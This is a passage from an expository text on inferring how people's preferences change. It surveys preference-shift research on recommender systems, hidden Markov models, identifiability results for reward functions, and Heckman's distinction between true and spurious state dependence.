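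Real trials are much smaller. ADAPT plans to have 75 people use its system for 36 weeks, with 12 decisions a week, or at most 32,400 decisions in total. It would take about 95 such trials to reach three million. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of 37 participants in the first HeartSteps trial, each with up to five decisions a day for 42 days. The analysis compared sending no suggestions, sending one whenever the person was available, and sending one only when the person was at home or work. The data could not rule out that the differences were zero, even though comparing three options is far easier than filling in a table of 102,400 cells.

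The amount of data needed also depends on whether the possible reward functions are known in advance. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that a learner that must be ready for any reward function needs a number of trajectories that grows with the square of the number of states. If the reward function will come from a limited set fixed beforehand, the number of trajectories grows only in proportion to the number of states, at least when the required accuracy is high. Adding an eleventh yes-or-no factor doubles the number of states, so it would roughly quadruple the data needed in the general case and double it in the restricted one. Their learner can also try any action to explore, whereas a designer could hardly let a system frighten people to find out how fear changes their preferences.

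### Fewer cells

Many of the 102,400 cells are probably similar. Whether a nudge energises a tired person may depend on how stressed they are, but it hardly depends on whether they recently stopped liking jazz. A factored model uses this similarity by giving each factor its own small table, which includes only the variables that affect that factor.

Suppose the next value of each of the ten factors depends only on its current value, two other factors, the situation and the action. Each factor's table then has $2^3 \times 20 \times 5 = 800$ cells. Every recorded transition adds an observation to all ten tables, so 30 observations per cell would take only 24,000 transitions if they were evenly spread. This is 128 times fewer than before, and fewer than the number of decisions in ADAPT. But participants in ADAPT are asked how they feel about exercise only once a week, so there will be at most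 2,700 direct measurements of the feeling the study is meant to change.

Factoring shrinks the tables only if few variables affect each factor, because the size of a factor's table grows exponentially with the number of variables that affect it (*Bilinear Classes*, 2021). If everything in a person's mind affects everything else, the tables become as large as the original one, and *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (2022) describes the estimation problem in that case as mostly intractable. The methods in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) also require the designer to know which variables affect which. For example, if reassurance calms only people who trust the assistant, but the designer leaves trust out of the table for worry, more data will only improve the estimate of the average effect across people who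 trust it and people who don't.

In ADAPT, experts supply this knowledge by drawing a diagram of what causes what. One of their working assumptions is that people skip the weekly survey because they are tired of the app. Under this assumption, once the model accounts for that tiredness, it can learn nothing more from a missing survey about how the person feels about exercise. The assumption is plausible, but if some people skip the survey because a week of exercise has made them miserable, the system will tend to overestimate how much they enjoy exercise.

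A factored transition function also does not reduce the number of reward functions. Step 2 still requires people in each of the 1,024 cognitive states. Even 10,000 people would average about ten per state, spread unevenly. To learn with fewer people, the designer would have to assume that the reward functions share structure too, for instance that tiredness lowers the value of a workout by the same amount whether or not the person is worried.

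### Cognitive states nobody has reached

When a cell has no observations, the counting formula divides zero by zero, and statisticians choose the value by convention. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2009) gives a state with no recorded departures probability 1 of staying the same. *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* instead makes every next state equally likely. If a designer applied these conventions to an action that nobody had tried, the system would plan, without evidence, as if the action had no effect on people under the first convention, or as if it moved them to a random state under the second.

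A factored model can do better when a combination of factors is new but each factor is familiar. If nobody in the data was tired, worried and lonely at once, the model can still combine what it learned about each factor. But it has no data on a factor that nobody has ever experienced, such as relying on the same AI assistant from childhood to old age.

Carroll and colleagues count a cognitive state as reachable if at least one policy has a nonzero chance of bringing it about. This includes policies that nobody has tried, so a state can be reachable before anyone has been in it. Interviews can't measure the reward function someone would have in such a state. If a researcher asks Alice to imagine forty years with her assistant and then rate a meal, she answers from her present cognitive state, so her answer is only a forecast of the reward function that step 2 is supposed to measure.

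Other cognitive states may be out of reach under any policy. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, and held that this observer must be omniscient. Someone might well want an assistant to serve the person they would be if they knew everything relevant, but nobody could be put in that group in step 2. Carroll and colleagues leave unreachable states out of their analysis and expect that including them would require even harder normative judgements.

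## Can changing preferences be learned when only choices are observed?

Algorithm 1 requires knowing each person's cognitive state, but a video or shopping platform usually has only a record of what it showed people and what they picked. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to learn changing preferences from such a record. Their experiments predate the DR-MDP paper by two years and use only simulated users, but they are the closest thing to a working implementation of the learning procedure that paper sketches.

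A recommender system shows someone a few items from a large catalogue. The person picks one, and the system uses that pick to help choose the next list. Carroll and colleagues wanted platforms to be able to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone used it.

In DR-MDP terms, the system's action $a_t$ is the list of items it shows at step $t$. The person picks item $c_t$. Their preferences $u_t$ are the part of their cognitive state $\theta_t$ that determines how they score each item.

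### Hidden states that respond to what is shown

A hidden Markov model describes something that moves between states nobody can see and produces visible signs as it goes. Here the hidden state is the person's cognitive state and the signs are their choices. In the ordinary version, the probability of moving from one state to another never changes. Carroll and colleagues use a version in which it depends on what the recommender shows:

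$$P(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t, a_t)$$

Suppose Alice places her six orders from the earlier example, three salads and then three burgers, through a delivery app. She is in one of two states, preferring either salad or burgers, and picks the meal she prefers 73% of the time. When we assumed her reward function was fixed, the two preferences were equally likely after all six orders.

Now suppose that she has a 10% chance of switching states between one meal and the next. After each order, the app multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7, as before. Before the next order, it moves 10% of each state's probability to the other state. The probability that Alice prefers salad is then 91% after the three salads and 19% after the three burgers. If she had ordered the burgers first, the final probability would have been 81%, so the sequence of her choices now matters.

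The model can include the app's influence by letting the switching probabilities depend on which page the app shows. Suppose a page full of burger photographs gives a salad-lover a 30% chance of switching and a burger-lover a 5% chance. After Alice's three salads, the app would forecast an 83% chance that she prefers salad the next evening if it shows her the plain page, and 64% if it shows her the photographs.

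This calculation is exact, but it needs the switching probabilities. The standard Baum–Welch algorithm can estimate both these probabilities and the link between states and signs from the visible signs. Carroll and colleagues decided against this algorithm because, by their description, it requires linear dynamics and a hidden state whose dimension is known in advance. They did not expect real people to meet either condition.

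### Training on choices alone

They trained a neural network instead. It reads the history $h_t$ of everything the person has seen and picked so far, and outputs a belief about their next preferences, meaning a probability for each possible $u_{t+1}$. A choice model then turns this belief into a prediction of what they will pick from the next list:

$$P(c_{t+1} \mid a_{t+1}, h_t) = \sum_{u} P(c_{t+1} \mid u, a_{t+1})\, P(u \mid h_t)$$

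The choice model is fixed in advance, and training changes only the network. Suppose the network gives an 80% probability that Alice prefers salad. The predicted probability that she orders one is then 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 64%. If she orders a burger, training adjusts the network to give a lower probability that someone with a similar history prefers salad. Over thousands of people, the network should learn to output preference probabilities that make the recorded choices likely, even though the training data never includes the preferences themselves.

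Anything the network has learned about how preferences change is implicit in how its beliefs change as the history grows, since it never produces a table of switching probabilities. Those beliefs can change because the person's preferences have changed, or because another choice has revealed more about preferences they already had.

The beliefs also depend on the assumed choice model. If Alice picked her preferred meal 95% of the time instead of 73%, the same 64% chance of a salad would correspond to a belief of only 65% that she prefers salad, instead of 80%. Carroll and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind almost unavoidable, and note that the earlier work they know of on preference shifts assumed the entire dynamics. Even with the right choice model, different beliefs can imply the same choices. Carroll and colleagues limited this problem by having the network build each belief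 out of four bell-shaped curves, which was enough to recover good beliefs in their experiments.

### Forecasting under a recommender nobody has used

To forecast what a new recommender would do to someone, the method runs the network forward in a loop:

1. From the person's real history, the network outputs a belief about their next preferences.
2. The new recommender picks a list to show them.
3. The program draws a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities.
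4. It adds the list and the simulated choice to the history, and returns to step 1.

The loop continues until the date of interest. Each run gives one possible future, so the program repeats the process many times and averages the beliefs.

The new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the training data, and the network's estimates for those histories could be badly wrong. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have used enough different recommenders over the years to reduce this problem.

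Earlier recommenders have already influenced the people in a forecast that starts today. A second network therefore uses someone's later choices to estimate what their preferences were when they joined the platform. A third starts from that estimate and predicts how those preferences would have changed by now if a different recommender had served that person from the beginning.

### Preferences on a circle

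No dataset records people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they could look up. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and an item's reward is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. An item that matches the preference exactly scores 1, one at right angles to it scores 0, and one in the opposite direction scores −1.

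The simulated users start with preferences around 130° and choose by the Boltzmann rule, adjusted for how common each kind of item is in the list. Their preferences change according to a model adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient for them. They expect future lists to resemble the current one and come to like what they expect to see.

How reliably people choose depends on where their preferences are on the circle. Reliability peaks at 80°, where $\beta$ is 1, and again at 270°, where $\beta$ is 4. People with preferences near 270° therefore pick what they like more consistently and get higher rewards from their choices. As Carroll and colleagues explain in the DR-MDP paper, a recommender trained on clicks by reinforcement learning scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. In this simulation, such a recommender can raise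 its score by moving people towards 270°. The researchers built this incentive into the simulation, so the simulation is not evidence that real platforms have it.

Carroll and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 trajectories of 10 steps each and tested it on another 2,500. They compared it with exact inference that used the true dynamics, the kind of calculation we did for Alice. The network predicted users' next preferences about as well, though it was given only lists and choices. This is a strong result because no method could do better on average than exact inference with the true dynamics.

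They then used the network to forecast preferences under a recommender that had produced none of the training data. This recommender always shows content at random, in proportion to how much of each kind exists. For a group of 1,000 users, the forecast resembled what happened.

That test was fairly easy, however, because in half of the trajectories, each list had an 80% chance of being exactly the one the random recommender would have shown. Since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, about 540 of the 10,000 trajectories should have consisted entirely of such lists. The researchers did this deliberately because they assumed a platform would have used something similar before. A recommender designed to change people's preferences would be a harder case.

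### Safe shifts

A forecast of how people will change does not show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They choose a few "safe shifts", ways for preferences to evolve that they are fairly willing to trust, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[R_{u_t}(c_t) - R_{u_t^{\text{safe}}}(c_t)\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is what the person prefers at time $t$ under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would prefer at time $t$ under the safe shift. The distance is large when the person likes what they pick but would have disliked it under the safe shift.

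One safe shift is no change, so that $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the person's initial preferences. Used alone, this would penalise every change, including those that come with growing up. The other is what the paper calls natural preference shifts, the way people's preferences would change under the random recommender. Ideally, the researchers would have liked to know how preferences would evolve in someone who could take in all the available content and fully control the process. Random lists are a practical substitute because they remove the recommender's own aims, but they still influence people by showing them more of whatever is most common in the catalogue.

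Suppose a recommender moves a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, and she then picks an item at 270°. The item scores 1 by her current preferences and cos 140°, or −0.77, by her initial ones. Suppose also that the random recommender would have moved her preferences to 80°. By those preferences, the item scores −0.98. The total is −0.75. If her preferences had stayed at 130° and she had picked an item there, the total would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

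Carroll and colleagues trained some recommenders to maximise only engagement, their term for the score under current preferences. They trained others with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts, which in practice meant maximising the sum of all three scores with equal weights. They also compared recommenders that plan ahead, trained by reinforcement learning, with short-sighted ones that consider only the next choice. In the results below, the recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users, and the scores were calculated using the users' true dynamics.

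| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead had the highest engagement and the lowest sum. It gathered users into one region of the circle, far from where they began, and their choices there were on average slightly worse than neutral by their initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 and the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

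The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise in the sum shows only that the training worked. Whether a higher sum is better for people depends on whether the safe shifts can be trusted, which the experiment cannot test. The loss of engagement is more informative because it shows how much engagement the recommender gives up by staying near the safe shifts, about 30% in this simulation.

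### When the learned model flatters a recommender

A real platform would not know the true dynamics of its users' preferences, and training a recommender on real people could harm them before anyone noticed. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the learned model in place of the simulated users. They trained the recommenders that planned ahead on the model's simulated choices, then scored them twice, once with the users' true dynamics and once with the model's estimates.

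| Score | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | With penalty, true | With penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| By initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| By natural preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than double the true score of 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was much closer, at 15.15 against a true score of 15.52. These errors shrank the gap between the two from 12.16 to 7.98, but the true gap was large enough that the model still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

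The score by natural preferences accounts for 3.31 of the 3.81 points of overestimation, and the learned model got the sign of this score wrong. On average, users would have disliked what they picked had their preferences evolved naturally, but the model estimated that they would have liked it. To compute this score, the model has to predict how users' preferences would have changed under a recommender they never had. In a separate test, Carroll and colleagues found that the network for this task was generally less accurate than the others. They suggest that it suffers both from errors in the estimated starting preferences and from having to predict for a recommender unlike those in its training data.

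The paper reports that the learned model preserves the relative ordering of the recommenders. It does so whenever a penalised recommender is compared with an unpenalised one, but not across all four recommenders that planned ahead. The penalised recommender trained on the simulated users had a true sum of 16.05, slightly above the 15.52 of the one trained in the learned model, but the estimates of 14.87 and 15.15 reverse their order. This matters little when the two are so close, but it shows that the model can misorder recommenders when the gap between them is smaller than its combined errors. For example, the unpenalised short-sighted recommender truly scored 9.69, while the unpenalised one that planned ahead scored 6.33 but was estimated at 8.91. If the model had underrated the short-sighted one by 1.18, as it did the best recommender, it would have ranked the worse of the two higher.

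The absolute score also matters if a platform has to decide whether to launch a recommender at all. Suppose it rejects any recommender that scores below 5. The unpenalised recommender's actual score is 3.36, so it should fail, but it would pass because its estimated score is 7.17.

In ordinary product testing, this kind of error may be tolerable. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) argues that overrating a new policy may do less harm in the long run than underrating it, because an overrated policy is then tried on real users, which reveals its true value. A trial works for clicks, which a platform can count. But it would not directly reveal that the recommender had changed people's preferences in ways they would once have objected to, and by then the change would already have happened.

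### What the simulation assumes

The method also relies on the choice model being roughly right. Carroll and colleagues tested this by giving the network the wrong values of $\beta$ around the circle. With moderate errors, its predictions stayed close to those of exact inference, but with larger errors they got worse. Its predictions of choices also got worse. Since a platform can observe choices, it could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts them best. But the test changed only how reliably people choose. In the earlier heroin example, a craving could belong either to the reward function or to the choice model without changing any predicted choice, so checking predictions would not reveal that kind of mistake.

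The simulated users are also simpler than real ones. They have to pick something from every list, and the only beliefs that affect their preferences are about what they will be shown next. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences also respond to beliefs about the world, and that learning these effects might take far more data, from a wider variety of recommenders.

The researchers adapted the preference dynamics from a theory, and a different adaptation could have given different results. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) notes that any psychological effect can be expressed mathematically in many ways. It recommends simulating each version to see whether its predictions are plausible across different recommenders and starting points, then checking those predictions against data from deployed systems. It considers a model implausible, for example,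 if people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between research that takes preference dynamics from existing theories and research that learns them from data. It puts the 2022 method in the second group. The method does learn from data, but its developers report only experiments that used data generated from a theory.

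### Tests with real viewers and shoppers

Later researchers have tested parts of this approach on real people. Most recent simulations based on past behaviour assume that preferences stay the same. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera note that this may not hold for children. But a few simulations forecast behaviour or represent changing states much as the 2022 method does.

Hsu and colleagues studied the screen on which new users of YouTube Music select artists they like. They trained simulated users on logs from the existing method of choosing which artists to show, then used them to forecast the effect of a new method. For one region and device type, they forecast that users would select 1.36% more artists and see 1.02% fewer. After the new method launched, a sample of 500,000 real users selected 1.17% more and saw 0.78% fewer. In both the forecast and the real data, the drop in artists seen was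 statistically significant, but the increase in selections was not.

This is good evidence that a model trained under one policy can forecast behaviour under another, at least when, as Hsu and colleagues state, the policies are not radically different. They also had data on what people listened to in the following weeks, which gave them a measure of taste from outside the session that the 2022 method lacks. But each person signs up only once, and in the model their musical tastes stay fixed during sign-up.

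Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, followed two million Netflix users over 35 days. Their model resembles the 2022 one: a network takes in what someone has watched and outputs their current preferences, and a Boltzmann rule turns these into a probability of choosing each of about 7,000 titles, with a bonus for titles that Netflix recommends. To test the model, they ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million people. Each group saw more recommendations from one category and fewer from the rest. The model's predictions of which titles would gain or lose viewers had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

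Zielnicki and colleagues also forecast that viewing would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, 12% if it recommended whatever was popular, and 4% if it returned to an algorithm like the one it used a decade ago. These changes are much larger than the one made in the experiment, so the experiment's success gives these forecasts less support. They also say that their main interest was not in separating the effect of past viewing on preferences from pre-existing differences between people. If someone watches a sports film and then a sports series, the film may have given them a taste for sport, or they may have had it already. Both explanations can lead to the same forecast of what they watch next.

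Forecasts can also get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong, as the learned model did in 2022. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shoppers with the results of a real experiment that randomly assigned users of a large Asian shopping platform to one of two product rankings. Each simulator ran 10,000 shoppers through the same two rankings. The best one, a small language model trained on real shopping sessions, reproduced 71% of the true difference in click rates. Four other purpose-built simulators reproduced between 2% and 30%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the difference, predicting 158% and 215% of its true size. Every simulator predicted the direction correctly, some only barely, but the test covered a single pair of rankings and the outcome was clicks.

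Hidden states have now been fitted to real histories on a large scale. In *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026) analysed an experiment with about 24 million Netflix users and fitted a hidden Markov model to 180 days of viewing by a tenth of them. The model has five states, which they call moods. In one, people mostly rewatch things, and in another they continue series they have started. They fitted it with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which Carroll and colleagues had rejected but which is easier to apply when there are only a few states. They chose five states because the fifth clearly improved predictions on later data, while a sixth added much less.

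New recommenders increased the number of days on which people watched something, mainly among those in the two most active moods, with little evidence of a benefit for people who were mostly inactive or rewatching. So a person's hidden mood affected how they responded to the recommender. The model cannot show whether the recommender changed anyone's mood, because its probabilities of moving between moods are the same whatever Netflix shows. In the example with Alice, such a model would give her the same 10% chance of switching whether or not the app showed her pages of burgers.

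To estimate that effect, researchers need a record of what each person saw, and those outside the platforms often lack one. *Why am I seeing this?* (2025) proposes averaging over the recommenders a platform might plausibly have used. The record matters because a person's behaviour may change only because the recommendations did. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary boost to celebrity content and describes how it can change the platform's estimate of what someone likes. The platform may then show them more celebrity content, and they may click on more of it, even if their taste hasn't changed.

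None of these experiments compared a forecast of changed preferences with a separate measurement of the same people's preferences afterwards. Research on animals has a similar gap. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses the movements of real mice to infer rewards that change over time, but it checks whether the method recovers the right rewards in simulated environments where the researchers had set the rewards.

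## When does behaviour fail to show whether preferences have changed?

In the delivery-app example, Alice ordered three salads and then three burgers, and a hidden Markov model gave an 81% probability that she now prefers burgers. The model allows no other reason for her orders to change, but there are several that don't involve a change in anyone's reward function. She may want salad as much as before but be choosing less carefully. She may have eaten the salads to prepare for something later, such as a week at the beach. Two people with different tastes may share the account. Or she may be new to the restaurant and have just discovered how good its burgers are.

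### Changed preferences or changed choosing

Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of each option depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in reward, so we can estimate this product from choices but not its two factors. Suppose Alice used to order salad 95% of the time and now orders it 73% of the time. If $\beta$ has been 1 throughout, salad's reward advantage over burgers has fallen from 3 to 1. If the advantage has been 1 throughout, $\beta$ has fallen from 3 to 1, so she wants salad as much as ever but picks it less reliably. Both explanations predict the same orders, so observing more orders would not show which is correct.

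The problem goes well beyond $\beta$. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Watching for longer cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function remains possible. Whatever policy a system then follows, it falls short of the best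 policy under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The theorem also covers behaviour that changes. If we apply it separately to Alice's salad period and her burger period, any reward function can fit either period, so the two periods can have different reward functions or the same one.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations of Alice's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be:

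- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply outputs what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she maximises her reward perfectly.
- She gets −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst option.

The three absurd explanations are short because any program that contains a planner and a reward function can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

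We can also turn a sensible explanation into an opposite one by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses. For example, Alice would order salad just as often if it were worth −2 to her instead of 2, a burger were worth −1 instead of 1, and $\beta$ were −1 instead of 1. She would then prefer burgers but tend to choose what she likes less. Since the two explanations are nearly the same length, we can't use simplicity to decide which is true.

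These results hold for programming languages in which the basic steps are short. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation of Alice is a single character, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones because they have to specify so much about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are wrong, the two kinds of explanation would be equally short, so choosing the shortest still would not identify the sensible ones.

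Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as choosing reasonably. One is that people don't systematically pick what they like least. To detect a change in preferences, a designer needs a further assumption about how the planner changes. The 2022 recommender method, for example, assumes that the choice model stays the same over time, so it has to attribute any lasting change in behaviour to preferences.

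The theorem allows any planner, but the problem is easier if the designer has a short list of plausible biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or undue optimism, and tried to infer their reward functions. When the method treated a biased person as rational but noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. When it assumed the right type of bias but not its exact strength, it still did better than the noisy-rational model.

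If the learner models a person's bias exactly, a biased person's behaviour could reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's would. In a driving example, a driver who plans well ahead takes the same path whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't. In randomly generated decision problems, all but one of the types of bias were more revealing than rational behaviour at some strength, given enough data.

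Like the researchers in the 2022 recommender study, Chan and colleagues used simulated people whose true reward functions they knew. With a real person, a designer has no known reward function against which to check an assumed bias. For example, if stress makes someone more short-sighted, a method that assumes constant foresight will probably record this as a change in what they want.

### Many rewards for one policy

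Even if a designer knew exactly how Alice chooses, many reward functions would fit her behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from one place to another. They may like the second place or merely dislike the first.

The ambiguity gets worse if the reward function can change from step to step. Suppose Alice is at home at six, and there is a café she can walk to. At six and again at seven, she can either stay where she is or walk to the other place, and then the evening ends. At six she walks to the café 73% of the time. At seven she walks half the time, wherever she is. Assume that $\beta = 1$ and that she plans ahead.

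In one explanation, her reward function is fixed. She values the walk no more than staying put, but she values an hour that begins in the café 1 more than an hour that begins at home. In another explanation, her reward function changes. At six, she values the walk itself at 1 and doesn't care about the café. By seven, she has stopped caring about the walk too. Both explanations predict her choices exactly.

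If her reward function cannot change, her choices at seven rule out the second explanation. Nothing comes after seven, so her indifference at seven shows that she does not value the walk for its own sake, and the same must have been true at six. But if her reward function can change, her choices at seven provide no information about what she wanted at six.

Shehab and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that gives every reward function that fits a policy:

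$$r_t(s, a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\nu_{t+1}(s')\right]$$

Here $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and $\nu_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at step $t$. For any choice of $\nu$ that is zero after the last step, the formula gives rewards that explain the behaviour perfectly.

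Shehab and colleagues test their methods on a grid of 25 squares with five actions and 50 steps. If the reward function can change at every step, 1,250 numbers (25 × 50) are left free. A fixed reward function has only 125 values (25 × 5), and these must account for all 6,250 action probabilities, so very few choices of $\nu$ work.

For a fixed reward function, another remedy is to watch the person in several environments. If someone moved the café further away, Alice's choices would show how much she would give up to be there. This assumes that she wants the same things in each environment and that her preferences don't change between observations.

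Shehab and colleagues instead get an answer by assuming that rewards follow a simple pattern over time. One of their methods looks for the explanation with the fewest switches between reward functions. It starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each interval for as long as one fixed reward function can explain the behaviour, then starting another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches. In the café example, it would return the explanation with no switch, even if Alice had stopped enjoying the walk.

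Their other method assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted mix of a few features, such as how much the person wants to be at home and how much they want water. Only the weights can change from step to step. The method has to find both the features and the weights, and many different sets of features give the same rewards. To compare the results with the truth, the researchers aligned the recovered features with the real ones, which nobody could do for an actual person.

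The first method also needs a great deal of data. The researchers simulated reward functions with five switches each and measured how many the method found:

| Recorded runs of the 50 steps | Average switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With too little data, the method reports too few changes, and in these tests it never reported too many. Each run repeats the same 50 steps, with preferences changing at the same points, whereas a real person lives through each period once. A designer could pool data from different people only if their preferences changed on the same schedule.

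The model also assumes that the person knows in advance how their rewards will change and values each later step by the reward function they will have then. Alice's original request does not fit this assumption, because it went against her later wishes.

### Differences between people that look like habits

So far, the behaviour has come from one person or from people who are all alike. A platform usually pools records from people who differ, which can make preferences appear to change when they haven't.

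Suppose 1,000 people each see two sports videos. Half of them are keen on sports and click on any sports video with probability 0.9, and the other half click with probability 0.1. Nobody's taste changes, and clicking on the first video doesn't affect whether someone clicks on the second. Of the 500 keen people, 450 click on the first video, and 405 of those click on the second. Of the other 500, 50 click on the first video, and 5 of those click on the second. In total, 500 people click on the first video, and 410 of them, or 82%, also click on the second. Of the 500 who don't click on the first, 90, or 18%, click on the second.

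Getting people to click on one sports video would not change their chance of clicking on a second. The pooled data look like a habit, however, because the chance of a second click is 82% after a first click and 18% without one. A platform that believed the first click made people want another video might work hard to get a first click from everyone.

Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two reasons why past behaviour can predict future behaviour. In true state dependence, an experience changes a person's preferences, prices or constraints, so they later behave differently from an otherwise identical person who did not have it. In spurious state dependence, past behaviour predicts future behaviour only because it reveals lasting differences between people.

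Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws from their own urn, and a red ball means that the event, here a click, happens. In the click example, people have different urns and always put the ball back, so the contents never change. With a true habit, people start with identical urns, and each red draw adds more red balls. In a third version, the contents of each urn change randomly between draws, whatever the person drew, so people's tastes change but their clicks are not the cause. In all three versions, people who have just clicked are more likely to click again.

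Longer records can help distinguish changed preferences from fixed differences between people. The group that clicked on the first sports video but not the second contains 45 keen people and 45 others, so half of them should click on a third. If everyone were alike and only the last response mattered, 18% would. Heckman similarly proposes estimating a separate baseline for each person, then checking whether their past behaviour predicts anything beyond it.

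Heckman's own data show how large the error can be. They cover three years of employment for white married women aged 45 to 59 in 1968, about 80% of whom worked in either all three years or none. The estimated effect of recent work on current employment was 1.46 in a model that ignored hidden differences between the women, but only 0.136 in one that allowed for them. There was still some evidence that working made later work more likely for this group, but there was none for women aged 30 to 44.

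The hidden differences also faded over time. Heckman estimated their correlation at about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 across two years. A fixed baseline for each person cannot represent tastes that drift. If someone is keener than usual for a month and clicks more, their clicks early in the month will predict more clicks later in it, which looks like a habit when measured against a fixed baseline.

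In some cases, even complete records cannot settle the question. Suppose everyone starts with one red and one black ball and, after each draw, puts the ball back with another of the same colour. Clicking now creates a real habit, and so does not clicking. The probability of two clicks in a row is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Now suppose that nobody ever changes, but that people's fixed click rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that a randomly chosen person clicks twice is the average of the squared click rate:

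$$\int_0^1 q^2 \, dq = \frac{1}{3}$$

The two models also agree on every longer sequence of clicks, so records of any length, from any number of people, would fit both equally well. In Heckman's version of the habit urn, only red draws add balls, so click rates rise over time and a researcher could detect the habit from a long record. To do so, the researcher has to assume something about the form the habit takes. Without such an assumption, they need an experiment that makes some people click at random.

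### People still finding out what they like

A person's behaviour can also change because they are learning. Someone new to a city may try a dozen restaurants before settling on two, though their taste in food hasn't changed.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured what happens when a system wrongly assumes that a person's way of acting is stationary (unchanging). They simulated people learning to move around a small grid with two rewarding squares and one hole. There were 25 possible reward functions, so a system that knew nothing would give the right one a 4% probability. After 181 attempts at the task, the system that assumed stationarity still gave it barely more than 4%. Its inferences were worst from the earliest attempts and improved with later ones, as people settled into a routine.

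One remedy is therefore to collect data only after people have practised, as researchers often do with task demonstrations. This assumes that practice teaches people how to get what they want without changing what they want.

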